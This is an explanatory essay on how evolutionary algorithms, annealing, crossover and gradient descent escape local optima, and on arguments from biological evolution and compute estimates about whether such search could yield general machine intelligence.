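# Can evolutionary and search-based methods escape local optima well enough to lead to general machine intelligence?

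## Local optima and the ways a search can leave them

Evolutionary algorithms are computer programs that look for good solutions by imitating natural selection. They produce candidates, score them, keep some, and vary the survivors to make the next batch. Engineers have used them since the 1960s. They belong to a wider family of search methods that includes gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks. With any of these methods, a search that keeps only improvements can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that is better than everything near it but may be far worse than the best available. How well a search can escape local optima bears on whether these methods can produce general machine intelligence, meaning an AI system about as capable as people across most cognitive work.

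### Search spaces, objectives and landscapes

The search space is the set of all candidate solutions a method can produce. For a delivery driver, it might be every order in which the van could visit its addresses. For a neural network of fixed design, it is every possible setting of the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The objective is the score the search is meant to raise, called fitness in work on evolutionary algorithms. People who train neural networks usually try to lower a loss instead, which is the same as raising its negative.

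A neighbourhood is a rule for which candidates count as one small change apart. Two delivery routes might be neighbours if swapping two stops turns one into the other. A local optimum is a candidate that no small permitted change improves, though better candidates exist elsewhere, and the global optimum is the best candidate in the whole space. Whether a candidate is a local optimum depends on the neighbourhood, because a route that can't be improved by swapping two stops can sometimes be improved by rearranging three.

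In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright proposed a picture that is still used, the fitness landscape, in which each candidate is a place and its score is the height of the ground. A local optimum is a peak, and the stretch of worse candidates between it and a higher peak is a fitness valley. The picture can mislead because real search spaces have far more than two horizontal directions, so a peak that looks isolated in some directions may connect to higher ground along a ridge in another.

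A task is deceptive when following improvements in its score leads the search away from the best solutions. This makes a deceptive landscape worse for the search than one that is only rugged.

### Three simple methods

Hill climbing starts from a candidate, scores all its neighbours, moves to the best one if it is better, and repeats. It stops at a local optimum, where no neighbour is better.

Gradient descent does something similar when the candidates are lists of real numbers and the loss changes smoothly. At the current point it calculates, for each number, how fast the loss would rise if that number grew a little. This list of slopes is the gradient. It then changes every number at once by a small amount in the downhill direction (new weights = old weights − step size × gradient) and recalculates the slopes. It stops making progress where every slope is zero, which can happen at a local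 minimum or where the loss is flat.

The simplest evolutionary algorithm has one parent and one child per round, and theorists call it the (1+1) EA. It works on strings of n bits:

1. Pick a random string as the parent.
2. Copy it, flipping each bit independently with probability 1/n.
3. If the child scores at least as well as the parent, it becomes the new parent. Otherwise discard it.
4. Go back to step 2.

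On average one bit flips per copy, and about 37% of copies of a long string differ from the parent in exactly one bit, so the (1+1) EA mostly behaves like hill climbing. But any number of bits can flip, so it can in principle leave any local optimum. How useful this is in practice depends on how long the escape takes.

### The Jump function

The standard problem for measuring the wait is Jump, an artificial problem that Droste, Jansen and Wegener introduced in 2002. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (Doerr, Le and colleagues, 2017) defines the score of an n-bit string by the number of ones it contains. If the string has at most n−k ones, or if all n bits are ones, the score is k plus the number of ones. Otherwise, the score is n minus the number of ones.

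With n = 20 and k = 3, a string with 17 ones scores 20. Changing a zero to a one drops the score to 2, and changing another drops it to 1, below the 3 that a string of all zeros gets. The string of 20 ones scores 23. So each of the 1,140 strings with exactly 17 ones is a local optimum, and in the valley of strings with 18 or 19 ones, the score rises back toward 17 ones. The (1+1) EA can drift from one of these local optima to another, but they are all three bits short of the string of 20 ones.

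To cross, the algorithm must flip the k remaining zeros in one copy and leave the other n−k bits alone. The chance of that is

(1/n)^k × (1 − 1/n)^(n−k)

per step, and since every attempt has the same chance, the expected wait is one divided by it. For n = 20 that comes to about 19,000 steps at k = 3 and about 131 million at k = 6. Each extra bit in the gap multiplies the wait by 19. Doerr and colleagues prove that the expected length of the whole run, climb included, lies between half this wait and three times it, so the climb itself hardly counts.

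Now compare random guessing, which ignores the scores altogether. There are 2^20 strings, so it needs about 1.05 million guesses on average. At k = 3 the evolutionary algorithm beats guessing by a factor of 55. At k = 6 it *loses* by a factor of 125. (This is partly an effect of short strings. With 100 bits and a gap of six the algorithm waits about 2.6 trillion steps, which is awful, but guessing would take about 10^30.)

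### Five ways out, and what they cost

The obvious remedy is to restart from a random point, which works when some starting points lie on the slopes of a better peak. Restarting is nearly useless on Jump because practically every climb ends k bits short of the top, so the search has to escape from there.

One option is to take larger jumps. Nothing forces the flip rate to be 1/n, and Doerr and colleagues show that the best fixed rate for Jump is k/n. Their formula gives the following expected waits at the local optimum for n = 20:

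| Method | Gap of 3 bits | Gap of 6 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate 1/20 (standard) | 19,000 | 131 million |
| Flip rate 3/20 | 4,700 | 854,000 |
| Flip rate 6/20 | 15,900 | 202,000 |
| Random flip rate, heavy-tailed | 10,400 | 1.07 million |
| Exactly k flips every time | 1,140 | 38,760 |
| Random guessing | 1.05 million | 1.05 million |

The right rate depends on the width k of the gap, which nobody knows beforehand. A rate that is off by a fraction ε slows the search by a factor of at least (1/6)·e^(kε²/5), so for wide gaps even a modest error makes the search impractically slow. Doerr and colleagues therefore propose drawing a new rate at every step from a heavy-tailed distribution, where large values are uncommon but not negligible. (The table uses a power law with exponent 1.5.) This is never the best choice for a given gap, but it is rarely a terrible one. In their experiments with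 a gap of eight bits, it beat the standard rate by a factor of at least 2,000 at every string length they tried. A related method, stagnation detection, raises the number of flips when the search has gone a long time without improving. *Stagnation Detection Meets Fast Mutation* (2022) combines it with heavy-tailed rates, and the combination can beat either method alone when several improvements lie at the same distance.

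The fifth row of the table is the most important, though. Larger jumps reduce the number of tries needed to cross the gap, but the search is still blind. Even if the width of the gap were known, the search would have to guess which k bits to flip, and the number of choices grows roughly like n^k.

A search can also walk through the valley, rather than leap over it, by sometimes accepting worse candidates. The Metropolis algorithm, which comes from physics, flips one random bit at a time. It always accepts a result that is at least as good, and it accepts one that is worse by δ with probability e^(−δ/T). The higher the temperature T, the more readily the search goes downhill. *Optimization by Simulated Annealing* (Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi, 1983) turned this into a general method, simulated annealing, which starts at a high temperature and gradually lowers it. *Simulated Annealing* (Bertsimas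 and Tsitsiklis) compares this to cooling a solid slowly so that it freezes at a minimum of energy. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi applied the method to the placement and wiring of computer components and to travelling-salesman problems with several thousand cities.

Jump is a bad case for the Metropolis algorithm. With n = 20 and k = 3, the first step into the valley loses 18 points, which the algorithm accepts at T = 1 about once in 66 million tries, and the next flip will probably lead straight back out. *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (Doerr, El Houssaini and colleagues, 2023) tests the algorithm on Cliff, a function that seems to suit it better. The score on Cliff rises with every one-bit, drops once by d points, and then rises again all the way to the optimum, so the search has to accept only one loss. Yet even with the best possible temperature, the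 Metropolis algorithm is slower than the (1+1) EA on most Cliff functions.

When few zeros remain, almost every flip makes things worse, so a search that tolerates losses slides back about as fast as it climbs. To finish an ordinary slope in reasonable time, it must accept a one-point loss with probability at most about (log n)/n. But then it accepts a loss of d points with probability at most about ((log n)/n)^d, which makes getting past the drop nearly as hard as leaping over it. A cooling schedule can help, and theorists have built problems that annealing solves efficiently but no fixed temperature does. Doerr and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper that annealing's success in practice is still partly unexplained.

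Recombination can draw on other climbers stuck in different places, which a lone climber doesn't have. For example, one parent might have its three zeros at positions 1, 2 and 3, and another at 4, 5 and 6. Their child takes each bit from either parent at random. It gets a one wherever the parents agree, and the chance that it also gets a one at all six places where they differ is (1/2)^6, or 1 in 64. For a gap of six bits the chance is 1 in 4,096. In general, for a gap of k bits, it is 4^−k, regardless of the length of the string.

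The difficulty is keeping such parents available. If all members of a population descend from one recent ancestor, they are nearly identical, and crossing them achieves little. A larger population doesn't help without crossover either. According to results collected in *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020), the standard mutation-only algorithms need on the order of n^k evaluations whatever their population size. Jansen and Wegener proved in 2002 that crossover speeds up Jump, but their proof only worked if the algorithm almost never used crossover. *A Tight O(4^k/p_c) Runtime Bound for a (μ+1) GA on Jump_k* (Opris, Lengler and Sudholt, 2024) analyses an algorithm much closer to normal practice, in which each pair of parents produces several competing children. It shows that the population spreads out over the local optima until a constant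 fraction of all crossings pair parents with no zeros in common. The proof requires a population at least on the order of k × n and a gap that is small compared with the square root of n, so it doesn't cover a gap of six in a string of twenty bits.

This is the most impressive of these escapes, but it works because Jump's local optima happen to surround the global one on all sides, so the good parts of two of them add up to the best solution. In many problems, the good parts of two solutions do not fit together. Recent theoretical work also covers algorithms that cross a mutated child with its parent. *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (2026) gives upper bounds on the time one of these algorithms takes to escape local optima on Jump. The bounds shrink as the number of children per round grows to about (2n)^(k/(k+1)), and get worse beyond that number.

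An archive stores earlier candidates, including lower-scoring ones, so that the search can branch from them again. It is meant to preserve stepping stones, candidates of little value by themselves that lead to better ones later. Quality-diversity search is the best-known version, and keeps the best candidate of each kind. On Jump, the kind can be the number of ones, which gives an archive of 21 slots for n = 20. At each step the search picks a filled slot at random, flips one random bit of its string, and stores the result if its slot is empty. A string with 18 ones scores badly, but it stays because it is the best of its kind, so the search can cross the valley one bit at a time. From the edge of the valley this takes at most about 770 steps on average for a gap of three and about 1,030 for a gap of six, compared with 19,000 and 131 million without the archive.

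This works because a designer chose to sort the strings by their number of ones, which is exactly the right feature for this problem. If the archive sorted them by their first four bits instead, the valley would be as hard to cross as before. The search also spends most of its effort on candidates that lead nowhere. On a plain slope with no valley, this archive would be up to about 21 times slower than simply climbing.

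Finally, one can change the problem's representation or its objective. Suppose the candidates are the whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the score has a single peak at 8 and falls steadily on both sides. If the numbers are written in ordinary binary and the search flips one bit at a time, then from 7, which is 0111, it can reach only 6, 5, 3 and 15, all of them worse. So 7 is a local optimum, purely because of the notation. In Gray code, where consecutive numbers always differ in a single bit, 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100, so the search can move from 7 to 8 with one flip and 7 is no longer a local optimum.

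Changing the objective can be just as effective. If the score rewards every additional 1 in the bit string, Jump no longer has local optima to escape, and the (1+1) EA solves it in on the order of n log n steps. But designing such a score requires knowing where the optimum lies, and in a real task a substitute score may introduce unwanted local optima. Novelty search drops the objective and rewards candidates for being unlike earlier ones.

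### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

Each of these remedies helps on some landscapes and hurts on others. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible objective functions on a finite search space. They count only distinct evaluations, ignoring repeat visits to a candidate. Averaged over all these functions, hill climbing is therefore no better at finding a maximum than hill descending, and neither beats random search.

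A small example shows why this is true across all possible functions. If there are three candidates and each scores 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. If the first candidate scores 1, four functions remain. The second candidate scores 1 in exactly two of those, and so does the third, so the first score gives no information about which to try next. The same is true for any number of candidates when every function is equally likely, so an algorithm cannot use the scores it has seen to choose better candidates.

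The theorem assumes that problems are drawn at random from all functions, but the problems people care about are not. Later work showed that the equality holds for a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that whenever it contains a function, it also contains every version that assigns the same scores to different candidates. *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives a formula for the number of such sets. For functions from three bits to one bit, only 511 of roughly 10^77 sets are closed. Igel and Toussaint acknowledge that this count settles little, since the rare closed sets might be the important ones. Their better argument concerns sets in which every function has fewer local optima than the maximum possible (524,288 for 20-bit strings), or in which scores never change as sharply between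 neighbours as they could. In either case, reassigning some function's scores among the candidates produces a function outside the set, so the theorem no longer applies.

Outside closed sets, some algorithms are better than others, but it does not follow that evolutionary algorithms are among the better ones. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) identifies a property of neighbourhoods under which local search beats blind search. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) reports differences between groups of algorithms on structured sets of binary functions. The theorem is close to neutral on the question of machine intelligence. It rules out a method that is best at everything, which nobody needs, and leaves open whether the tasks that demand intelligence have structure that a practical search can use.

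### Where a search is stuck, and what counts as escaping

So far "the search" has meant a single process on a single space. In AI there are several spaces at once, one on top of another:

| Level | What varies | What being stuck looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside a network of fixed design | No small adjustment lowers the loss |
| Behaviours | What an agent does | It repeats a safe routine for a modest score |
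| Architectures | The layout of layers and connections | Every small rewiring does worse |
| Programs | Source code | Every small edit breaks the program or slows it |
| Design principles | The ideas behind a family of programs | New programs appear, all built on the same few ideas (principle-level collapse) |
| Research directions | The approaches a field works on | Refining the favoured approach always pays better than starting another |

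A search that escapes local optima in a network's weights can still be limited by the network's architecture. One example is the exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network with a single layer of threshold units gets at most three of the four cases right, whatever its weights, so even a perfect search over those weights would fail on one case. Adding a hidden layer makes a solution possible, though the search still has to find suitable weights.

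Almost any method with some randomness eventually escapes a local optimum, so "well enough" needs a definition. Three tests are useful, and a method can pass one and fail another.

The least demanding test is to beat simple baselines, such as random guessing or hill climbing with restarts, given the same number of evaluations. On 20 bits, the (1+1) EA beats random guessing when the gap is three but loses to it when the gap is six. This test is easy to forget when an elaborate system has produced something impressive after millions of attempts.

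A harder test is whether a search can reach solutions known to be attainable. On Jump with a gap of three, a search stuck at 20 has 87% of the known maximum of 23, but it can't reach 23 by climbing further. In open problems the optimum is unknown, so the search has to be compared with a result that people or another method have already achieved. Matching that result shows that the search got past a particular obstacle, but gives little indication of how much more improvement is possible.

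The most important test for general intelligence is whether the gains carry over to new tasks. A flip rate of 6/20 is excellent for a gap of six, but at a gap of three it takes more than three times as long as the rate suited to that gap. Wolpert and Macready warned in 1997 against generalising from how an algorithm with particular settings performs on a few sample problems. Their warning applies even more to a search that somebody has tuned, sorted or recoded for one task, because the designer's knowledge of that task helped it cross the valley.

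## Biological evolution as evidence that search can produce intelligence

Biological evolution produced human beings without a designer to tune it or recode its problems. It is the only search known to have reached general intelligence unaided. Some philosophers and AI researchers conclude from this that people can build machines as intelligent as themselves, perhaps by running a similar search on computers. In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the situation to heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people mastered it.

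### The argument and its premises

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument two premises in *The Singularity* (2010). The first is that evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means. The second is that if evolution can do that, then people can probably produce human-level AI before long. Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the first premise, so whether the argument succeeds depends on the second.

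Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, split the argument into two versions. Both start by inferring that human intelligence was "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that a smooth path of small improvements leads to it and that most planets with life get there. They then diverge:

- **Problem difficulty.** If blind evolution could find intelligence without extraordinary luck, engineers should not find it extremely difficult either, whatever method they use.
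- **Evolutionary algorithms.** Computers will soon be fast enough to repeat the relevant part of natural selection on a human timescale, so evolutionary algorithms will produce comparable results.

The argument from problem difficulty requires an independent reason to trust engineers. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a reader who is optimistic enough about engineers does not need the evidence from evolution. The argument from evolutionary algorithms requires an estimate of the computing power involved. Both arguments fail if intelligence was hard for evolution to produce.

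### Why success on Earth is weak evidence

If intelligence were so hard to evolve that only one living planet in 10^1000 ever produced it, the inhabitants of that planet would still find that evolution had succeeded there. They would find the same thing if nearly every living planet produced intelligence. This is an observation selection effect. Nobody is around to observe the failures, so one observed success provides little evidence about how common successes are.

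Our own existence is weak evidence that evolution readily produces intelligence, and how weak depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the question with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You wake up and learn that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of the set of observers. Everyone in the heads world is in the first ten rooms, but only 1% of those in the tails world are, so the probability of heads is 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence favours worlds with many observers. That makes tails a hundred times likelier than heads before you learn your room number, which cancels the evidence from the room and leaves the odds even.

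The Self-Indication Assumption almost settles the question in favor of the evolutionary argument before any biological evidence is considered, because worlds where intelligence evolves easily contain vastly more observers like us. Even strong biological evidence to the contrary would barely change the conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people may find it objectionable to settle an empirical question this way. The assumption also makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, provided one gives that possibility a prior probability above zero.

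If we use only the Self-Sampling Assumption, and count evolved intelligent beings as the observers, our own existence is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves. The useful evidence then comes from facts that observers were not bound to find, such as intelligence in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools. Our existence didn't depend on either of these developments, so they suggest that this much intelligence is fairly easy to evolve from a wormlike ancestor.

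But that starting point already included nerve cells, and evolving them may have been the lucky step. The octopus may also have a kind of brain that cannot be scaled up, much as a chess program cannot be extended into a general intellect. Human-level intelligence has appeared only once, though humans may have prevented a second case by taking over the planet. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence is compatible with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. They think it should still raise our confidence in human-level AI, because it rules out many specific ways in which intelligence could have been hard to evolve.

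### Hard steps and the timing of evolution

The timing of evolution seems to offer further evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed the hard-steps model, in which intelligence requires several steps in sequence, each expected to take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Almost every planet therefore fails to produce intelligence. On the rare planets that complete all n steps within the habitable time T, the average gap between one step and the next is T/(n+1), and so is the average gap between the last step and the end of habitability.

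Among planets where observers evolved, a hard step a thousand times less likely than another takes no longer on average, because observers evolve only where every step happens in time. A step that looks quick in the fossil record may therefore still have been hard. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and if the planet has roughly another billion habitable years, the formula gives between four and five hard steps. Popular candidates include the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, and eukaryotic cells, the complex cells of animals and plants.

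Mills, Macalady, Frank and Wright challenged this model in *A Reassessment of the "Hard-Steps" Model for the Evolution of Intelligent Life* (2025). They argue that the Earth's environment may have determined when each step happened. For instance, animals could not spread until there was enough oxygen, and humans may have appeared late because the conditions they needed arose late. A step that seems to have happened only once might also have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out, or the first lineage to take the step might have occupied the niche and shut out later ones.

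If they are right, the uniqueness of complex cells is poor evidence that they are improbable. This removes one reason to believe in hard steps, but it doesn't show that the steps were easy, and the selection effect remains. It would still affect how hard it is to imitate evolution, because an engineer doesn't have to wait a billion years for oxygen levels to rise.

*The emergence of eukaryotes as an evolutionary algorithmic phase transition* proposes that the origin of eukaryotes, one of these candidate steps, was the kind of shift seen in some search algorithms. These algorithms take longer as the problem grows, up to a maximum, and then speed up once the system shifts to a different type of solution. In the terms of the previous section, such a shift would be closer to a change of representation than to a lucky long jump.

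### Rugged landscapes in theory and in the laboratory

The selection effect applies to the entire evolution of people from microbes. Smaller evolutionary steps are easier to study because biologists can repeat them and count the failures.

When Sewall Wright introduced the fitness landscape in 1932, he was worried about local optima. He thought selection would easily carry a species to the nearest peak, but that innumerable higher peaks might lie across valleys of lower fitness. His solution was that species split into small local populations, in which chance can spread a gene even if it lowers fitness.

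In the late 1980s Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues formalized the worry about local optima in the NK model. The model has n genes, each in one of two versions. Each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own version and on the versions of K other genes, and total fitness is the sum of these contributions. If K is 0, each gene has a best version regardless of the rest, so the landscape has a single peak. If K is 1, the landscape can already have more than one. Suppose two genes depend on each other and their totals are 1.1 for 00, 0.4 for 01, 0.6 for 10 and 1.7 for 11. Changing either gene alone from 00 lowers fitness, so 00 is a local optimum, although 11 is fitter.

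When every gene's effect depends on every other gene, neighbouring genotypes (complete sets of gene versions) have unrelated fitness. With n genes, each genotype then has a 1 in n+1 chance of being fitter than all n of its neighbours. For 20 genes, that gives about 50,000 local optima, most of them mediocre, among roughly a million genotypes. If real genes behaved like this, Wright's worry would be well founded.

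In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) edited nine consecutive DNA letters in a gene of the bacterium *E. coli* and obtained nearly all of the 4^9 = 262,144 possible versions. The gene encodes an enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks, so they grew the mutants together in a low dose of the drug and sequenced the population before and after to see which versions had become more common. About 93% of the versions did not work. The team analysed a connected region of 135,178 versions, made up of almost all the working ones and their non-working neighbours.

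This region has 514 peaks, of which only 74 (14%) are high. Papkou and colleagues simulated a million populations, each starting from a random version and accepting mutations with the probability that population genetics predicts. Of these populations, 76.5% ended on a high peak.

That figure counts populations rather than paths. From two mutations away, 86% of the shortest paths to a high peak go uphill at every step. That share falls to 21% from five mutations away and 1% from nine. But nine mutations can happen in 362,880 orders, so even 1% leaves about 3,600 uphill paths. An average version has about 1,200 uphill shortest paths to high peaks and two to low ones. The team started a thousand populations from each of a thousand versions. For 21% of those versions, none of the populations reached a high peak. Failure in this landscape therefore depends heavily on where the search begins.

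Li and Zhang (2025), in *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, tested whether other landscapes are as forgiving. They reproduced the result, and then examined five more measured landscapes, including those of a yeast RNA, a fluorescent protein and the coronavirus spike. The share of simulated populations that reached the top 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. In an NK model with nine sites it fell from 100% to 24.8% as K rose from 0 to 8. (At the lowest values of K there are too few peaks for a fair comparison.)

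Even on a fully random landscape, a climb reaches the top 14% of peaks 24.8% of the time, which makes that figure a useful baseline. All six measured landscapes exceed this baseline, one only narrowly. Li and Zhang also dispute how rugged the *E. coli* region is. Papkou and colleagues had estimated that it has almost as many peaks as a fully random landscape, but Li and Zhang's shuffled versions had three to eleven times as many peaks as the region itself. On their account, the search did well partly because the landscape was fairly smooth.

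These experiments show that natural selection can often get past many poor local optima in a short stretch of DNA. They are not direct evidence about brains, which depend on thousands of interacting genes. A high peak here means one in the top seventh of all peaks, not necessarily the best one.

### A long wait for citrate

The best-known laboratory example of a rare innovation comes from Richard Lenski's long-term experiment. In 1988 Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from one ancestral strain, and researchers have kept them growing on a small amount of glucose each day ever since. Their growth medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't take up when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population began to eat the citrate.

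Lenski's group tested whether its *E. coli* population had evolved to eat citrate through one very rare mutation or whether earlier changes had prepared it. The group restarted evolution from samples it had frozen at different points. *Historical Contingency and the Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population of Escherichia coli* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) reports that no citrate eaters appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced them significantly more often, so some preparatory mutation had apparently arisen by generation 20,000.

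This is a good example of a stepping stone, but not necessarily of crossing a fitness valley, since the replays do not show that the preparatory mutation was harmful when it appeared. The conditions of the experiment also explain part of the delay. In *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection Requires citT and dctA*, Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016) selected ordinary *E. coli* directly for eating citrate and got citrate eaters within 12 to 100 generations, compared with tens of thousands in the earlier environment, which rewarded growth on glucose.

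### Climbing can be slow even without getting stuck

Reaching even the nearest fitness peak, which Wright assumed was easy, can take more steps than any population could complete. Kaznatcheev (2013) proved in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* that the NK model, even with K = 2, includes landscapes and starting points from which the length of every uphill path to any local optimum grows exponentially with the number of genes.

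Kaznatcheev shows that no evolutionary process, even with sex, large populations or random drift, can efficiently reach a local optimum on all these landscapes, unless a class of problems that computer scientists believe to be intractable turns out to be easy. He also describes landscapes with a single peak and a short uphill route to it from everywhere, where a population taking random improvements is still likely to need an enormous amount of time to reach the peak.

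These are worst cases, which may be rare in nature. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) identifies a class of single-peaked landscapes on which random uphill steps and simulated annealing are both fast, although always taking the best available step can require exponentially many steps. But *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (Kaznatcheev and Volgering, 2026) shows that even simple landscapes, in which the interactions between genes form a sparse, chain-like pattern, can require exponentially many steps from every method that only moves uphill.

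This does not defeat the evolutionary argument, which requires only that evolution produced human intelligence, not that it reached any kind of optimum. If anything, the proofs undermine the common inference that a species or program whose improvement has slowed must be at a local optimum, since it may still be many improvements away from one.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

The argument from evolutionary algorithms also depends on having enough computing power. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the amount required by counting neurons, assuming that testing a candidate's fitness means simulating its brain. They put the number of insects alive at any time at 10^19, and generously give each the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly. Adding the other animals brings the total to about 10^25 neurons. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, and a billion years is about 3×10^16 seconds. Multiplying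 the total number of neurons by this number of seconds gives 3×10^41 neuron-seconds to simulate.

The computation required then depends on how detailed each simulated neuron must be. A large AI training run in 2025 took about 5×10^26 operations, and the computation used in the largest runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. The last column below shows how long that growth would have to continue before one run could repeat evolution.

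| Operations per neuron per second | Total operations | Multiple of the 2025 run | Years at 5x growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very abstract model) | 3×10^41 | 6×10^14 | 21 |
| 1,000 (simple model) | 3×10^44 | 6×10^17 | 25 |
| 1.2 million (realistic electrical model) | 4×10^47 | 8×10^20 | 30 |
| 12 billion (detailed model of each cell's parts) | 4×10^51 | 8×10^24 | 36 |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to perform 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second to finish in one year, though their own inputs give a low end of about 10^34. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on forecasting advanced AI, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, uses rerunning evolution as its most computationally demanding benchmark, with a central estimate close to the first row.

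Simulating neurons in enough detail to need ten orders of magnitude more computation adds only 15 years, so the growth rate of computation matters much more. If computation only doubled every year, the first row would take 49 years. If it grew tenfold every 6.7 years, the pace Shulman and Bostrom cite for ordinary computers, the first row would take about a century.

Fivefold annual growth for 21 years is also not credible, because much of the recent growth has come from higher spending. If computing per dollar improves at the pace just mentioned, a dollar will buy about 1,400 times as much computing after 21 years, and spending would have to rise more than 400-billion-fold to cover the rest. Starting from a run that cost $100 million, that is hundreds of thousands of times the annual output of the world economy, so hardware alone will not close this gap.

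A more efficient search might need far less computation than evolution did. Evolution keeps producing mutations that are reliably lethal, and much of natural selection acts on things like immune systems. Evolution also wasn't aimed at intelligence, whereas an engineer could reward intelligence directly, with tests that gradually get harder. (Open-ended search algorithms deliberately copy evolution's lack of a fixed target.) Shulman and Bostrom think the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and see no good way to choose between these figures. Savings of 10 orders of magnitude would cut the 21 years in the first row to seven, and with savings of 15, the 2025 run would already have been large enough.

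Other assumptions raise the amount of compute required. The table excludes the compute needed to simulate bodies or an environment, which already existed in nature. It also assumes that one Earth is enough. If only one living planet in a million produces intelligence, a rerun needs a million Earths, which adds nearly nine years at fivefold annual growth in compute. If the figure is one in 10^1000, no computer will ever be large enough. Because of the selection effect, Earth's history alone can't provide a safe upper bound on the compute required.

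### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might work like the brain, thinks this calculation concerns the wrong process. In *Against Evolution as an Analogy for How Humans Will Create AGI* (2021), he separates two levels of search, evolution's search over genomes and the learning that the resulting brains do during a lifetime. He expects programmers to do evolution's part by writing the learning algorithm themselves, with automated search filling in a few details at most. Machine learning has mostly developed this way, with people inventing the training methods and computers running them. Blind search for a learning algorithm is also extremely inefficient, because testing each candidate properly may require something like a lifetime of training.

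A human brain uses far less computation over 30 years than evolution did. At one operation per neuron per second, a brain of 10^11 neurons uses about 10^20 operations in that time, compared with 3×10^41 for all of evolution. Even with the realistic electrical model, the brain's total is about 10^26 operations, less than the 2025 training run. If Byrnes is right, the obstacle is finding the right algorithm, and the table above is nearly irrelevant.

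This objection is strong against the argument from evolutionary algorithms but much weaker against the argument from problem difficulty. Evolution found a learning algorithm that leads to human intelligence, and its instructions fit into a genome of about three billion letters, or less than a gigabyte. Such an algorithm therefore exists and is not impossibly long, which is encouraging for anyone trying to write one.

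Defenders of the analogy can also reply that designers don't write everything that matters. Large language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights. Gradient descent, not a programmer, produced that procedure while training the models to predict text. This shows that a search over weights can produce some ability to learn, though researchers dispute whether that ability can grow into anything like the learning a brain does over years.

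Another reply is that research is also a search. People try many designs, keep the ones that score well and vary them, so the field may get stuck on a favoured approach as a population can on a local optimum. But researchers can also work out why a design failed and borrow ideas from unrelated fields, and natural selection can do neither. The more their success depends on these abilities, the less we can infer from evolution about how long they will take.

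## Gradient descent and evolution strategies on network weights

Nearly all current AI systems use gradient descent to find their weights. Because the loss of a neural network has a complicated shape, researchers long feared that training would stop at the local minimum nearest the starting point, where no small change to the weights reduces the loss, and that the loss there would be far above the lowest available.

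### The saddle-point argument

The fear that gradient descent would get stuck in poor local optima came partly from one-dimensional pictures, in which a random wavy curve has hollows at many heights and a ball rolling down it stops in the first one. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* that this picture is a poor guide to functions of many variables.

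At a point where every slope is zero, the curvature determines whether the loss bends up or down as the search moves away. A network with 100 weights has 100 independent directions to check, and the curvatures along them are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. If the loss bends up in all 100 directions, the point is a local minimum. If it bends up in some and down in others, the point is a saddle point, like a mountain pass, and there is a way down.

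If a fair coin decided whether the loss curved up or down in each of 100 directions around a point with zero gradient, the chance that it curved up in all of them, making the point a local minimum, would be 2^-100, or about one in 10^30. Modern networks have billions of weights, so on this reasoning a search would never meet a local minimum.

The curvatures at a flat point all belong to the same matrix, so they are not independent, and they shift together as the loss changes. If they were independent coin flips, good minima would be as rare as bad ones. Dauphin and colleagues rely on a 2007 result by the physicists Bray and Dean about random landscapes. At a high loss, many of the curvatures at a flat point are negative. As the loss falls, the whole distribution moves toward positive values, until every curvature is positive at the global minimum. A flat point with a high loss is therefore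 almost certainly a saddle, while the local minima have losses close to the best one.

Dauphin and colleagues checked this on a small network that classified shrunken images. They found flat points at various losses, and those with higher loss had a larger share of downward directions, as predicted. But the curvatures did not follow the exact distribution from the theory, and results from such a small network are weak evidence about a language model.

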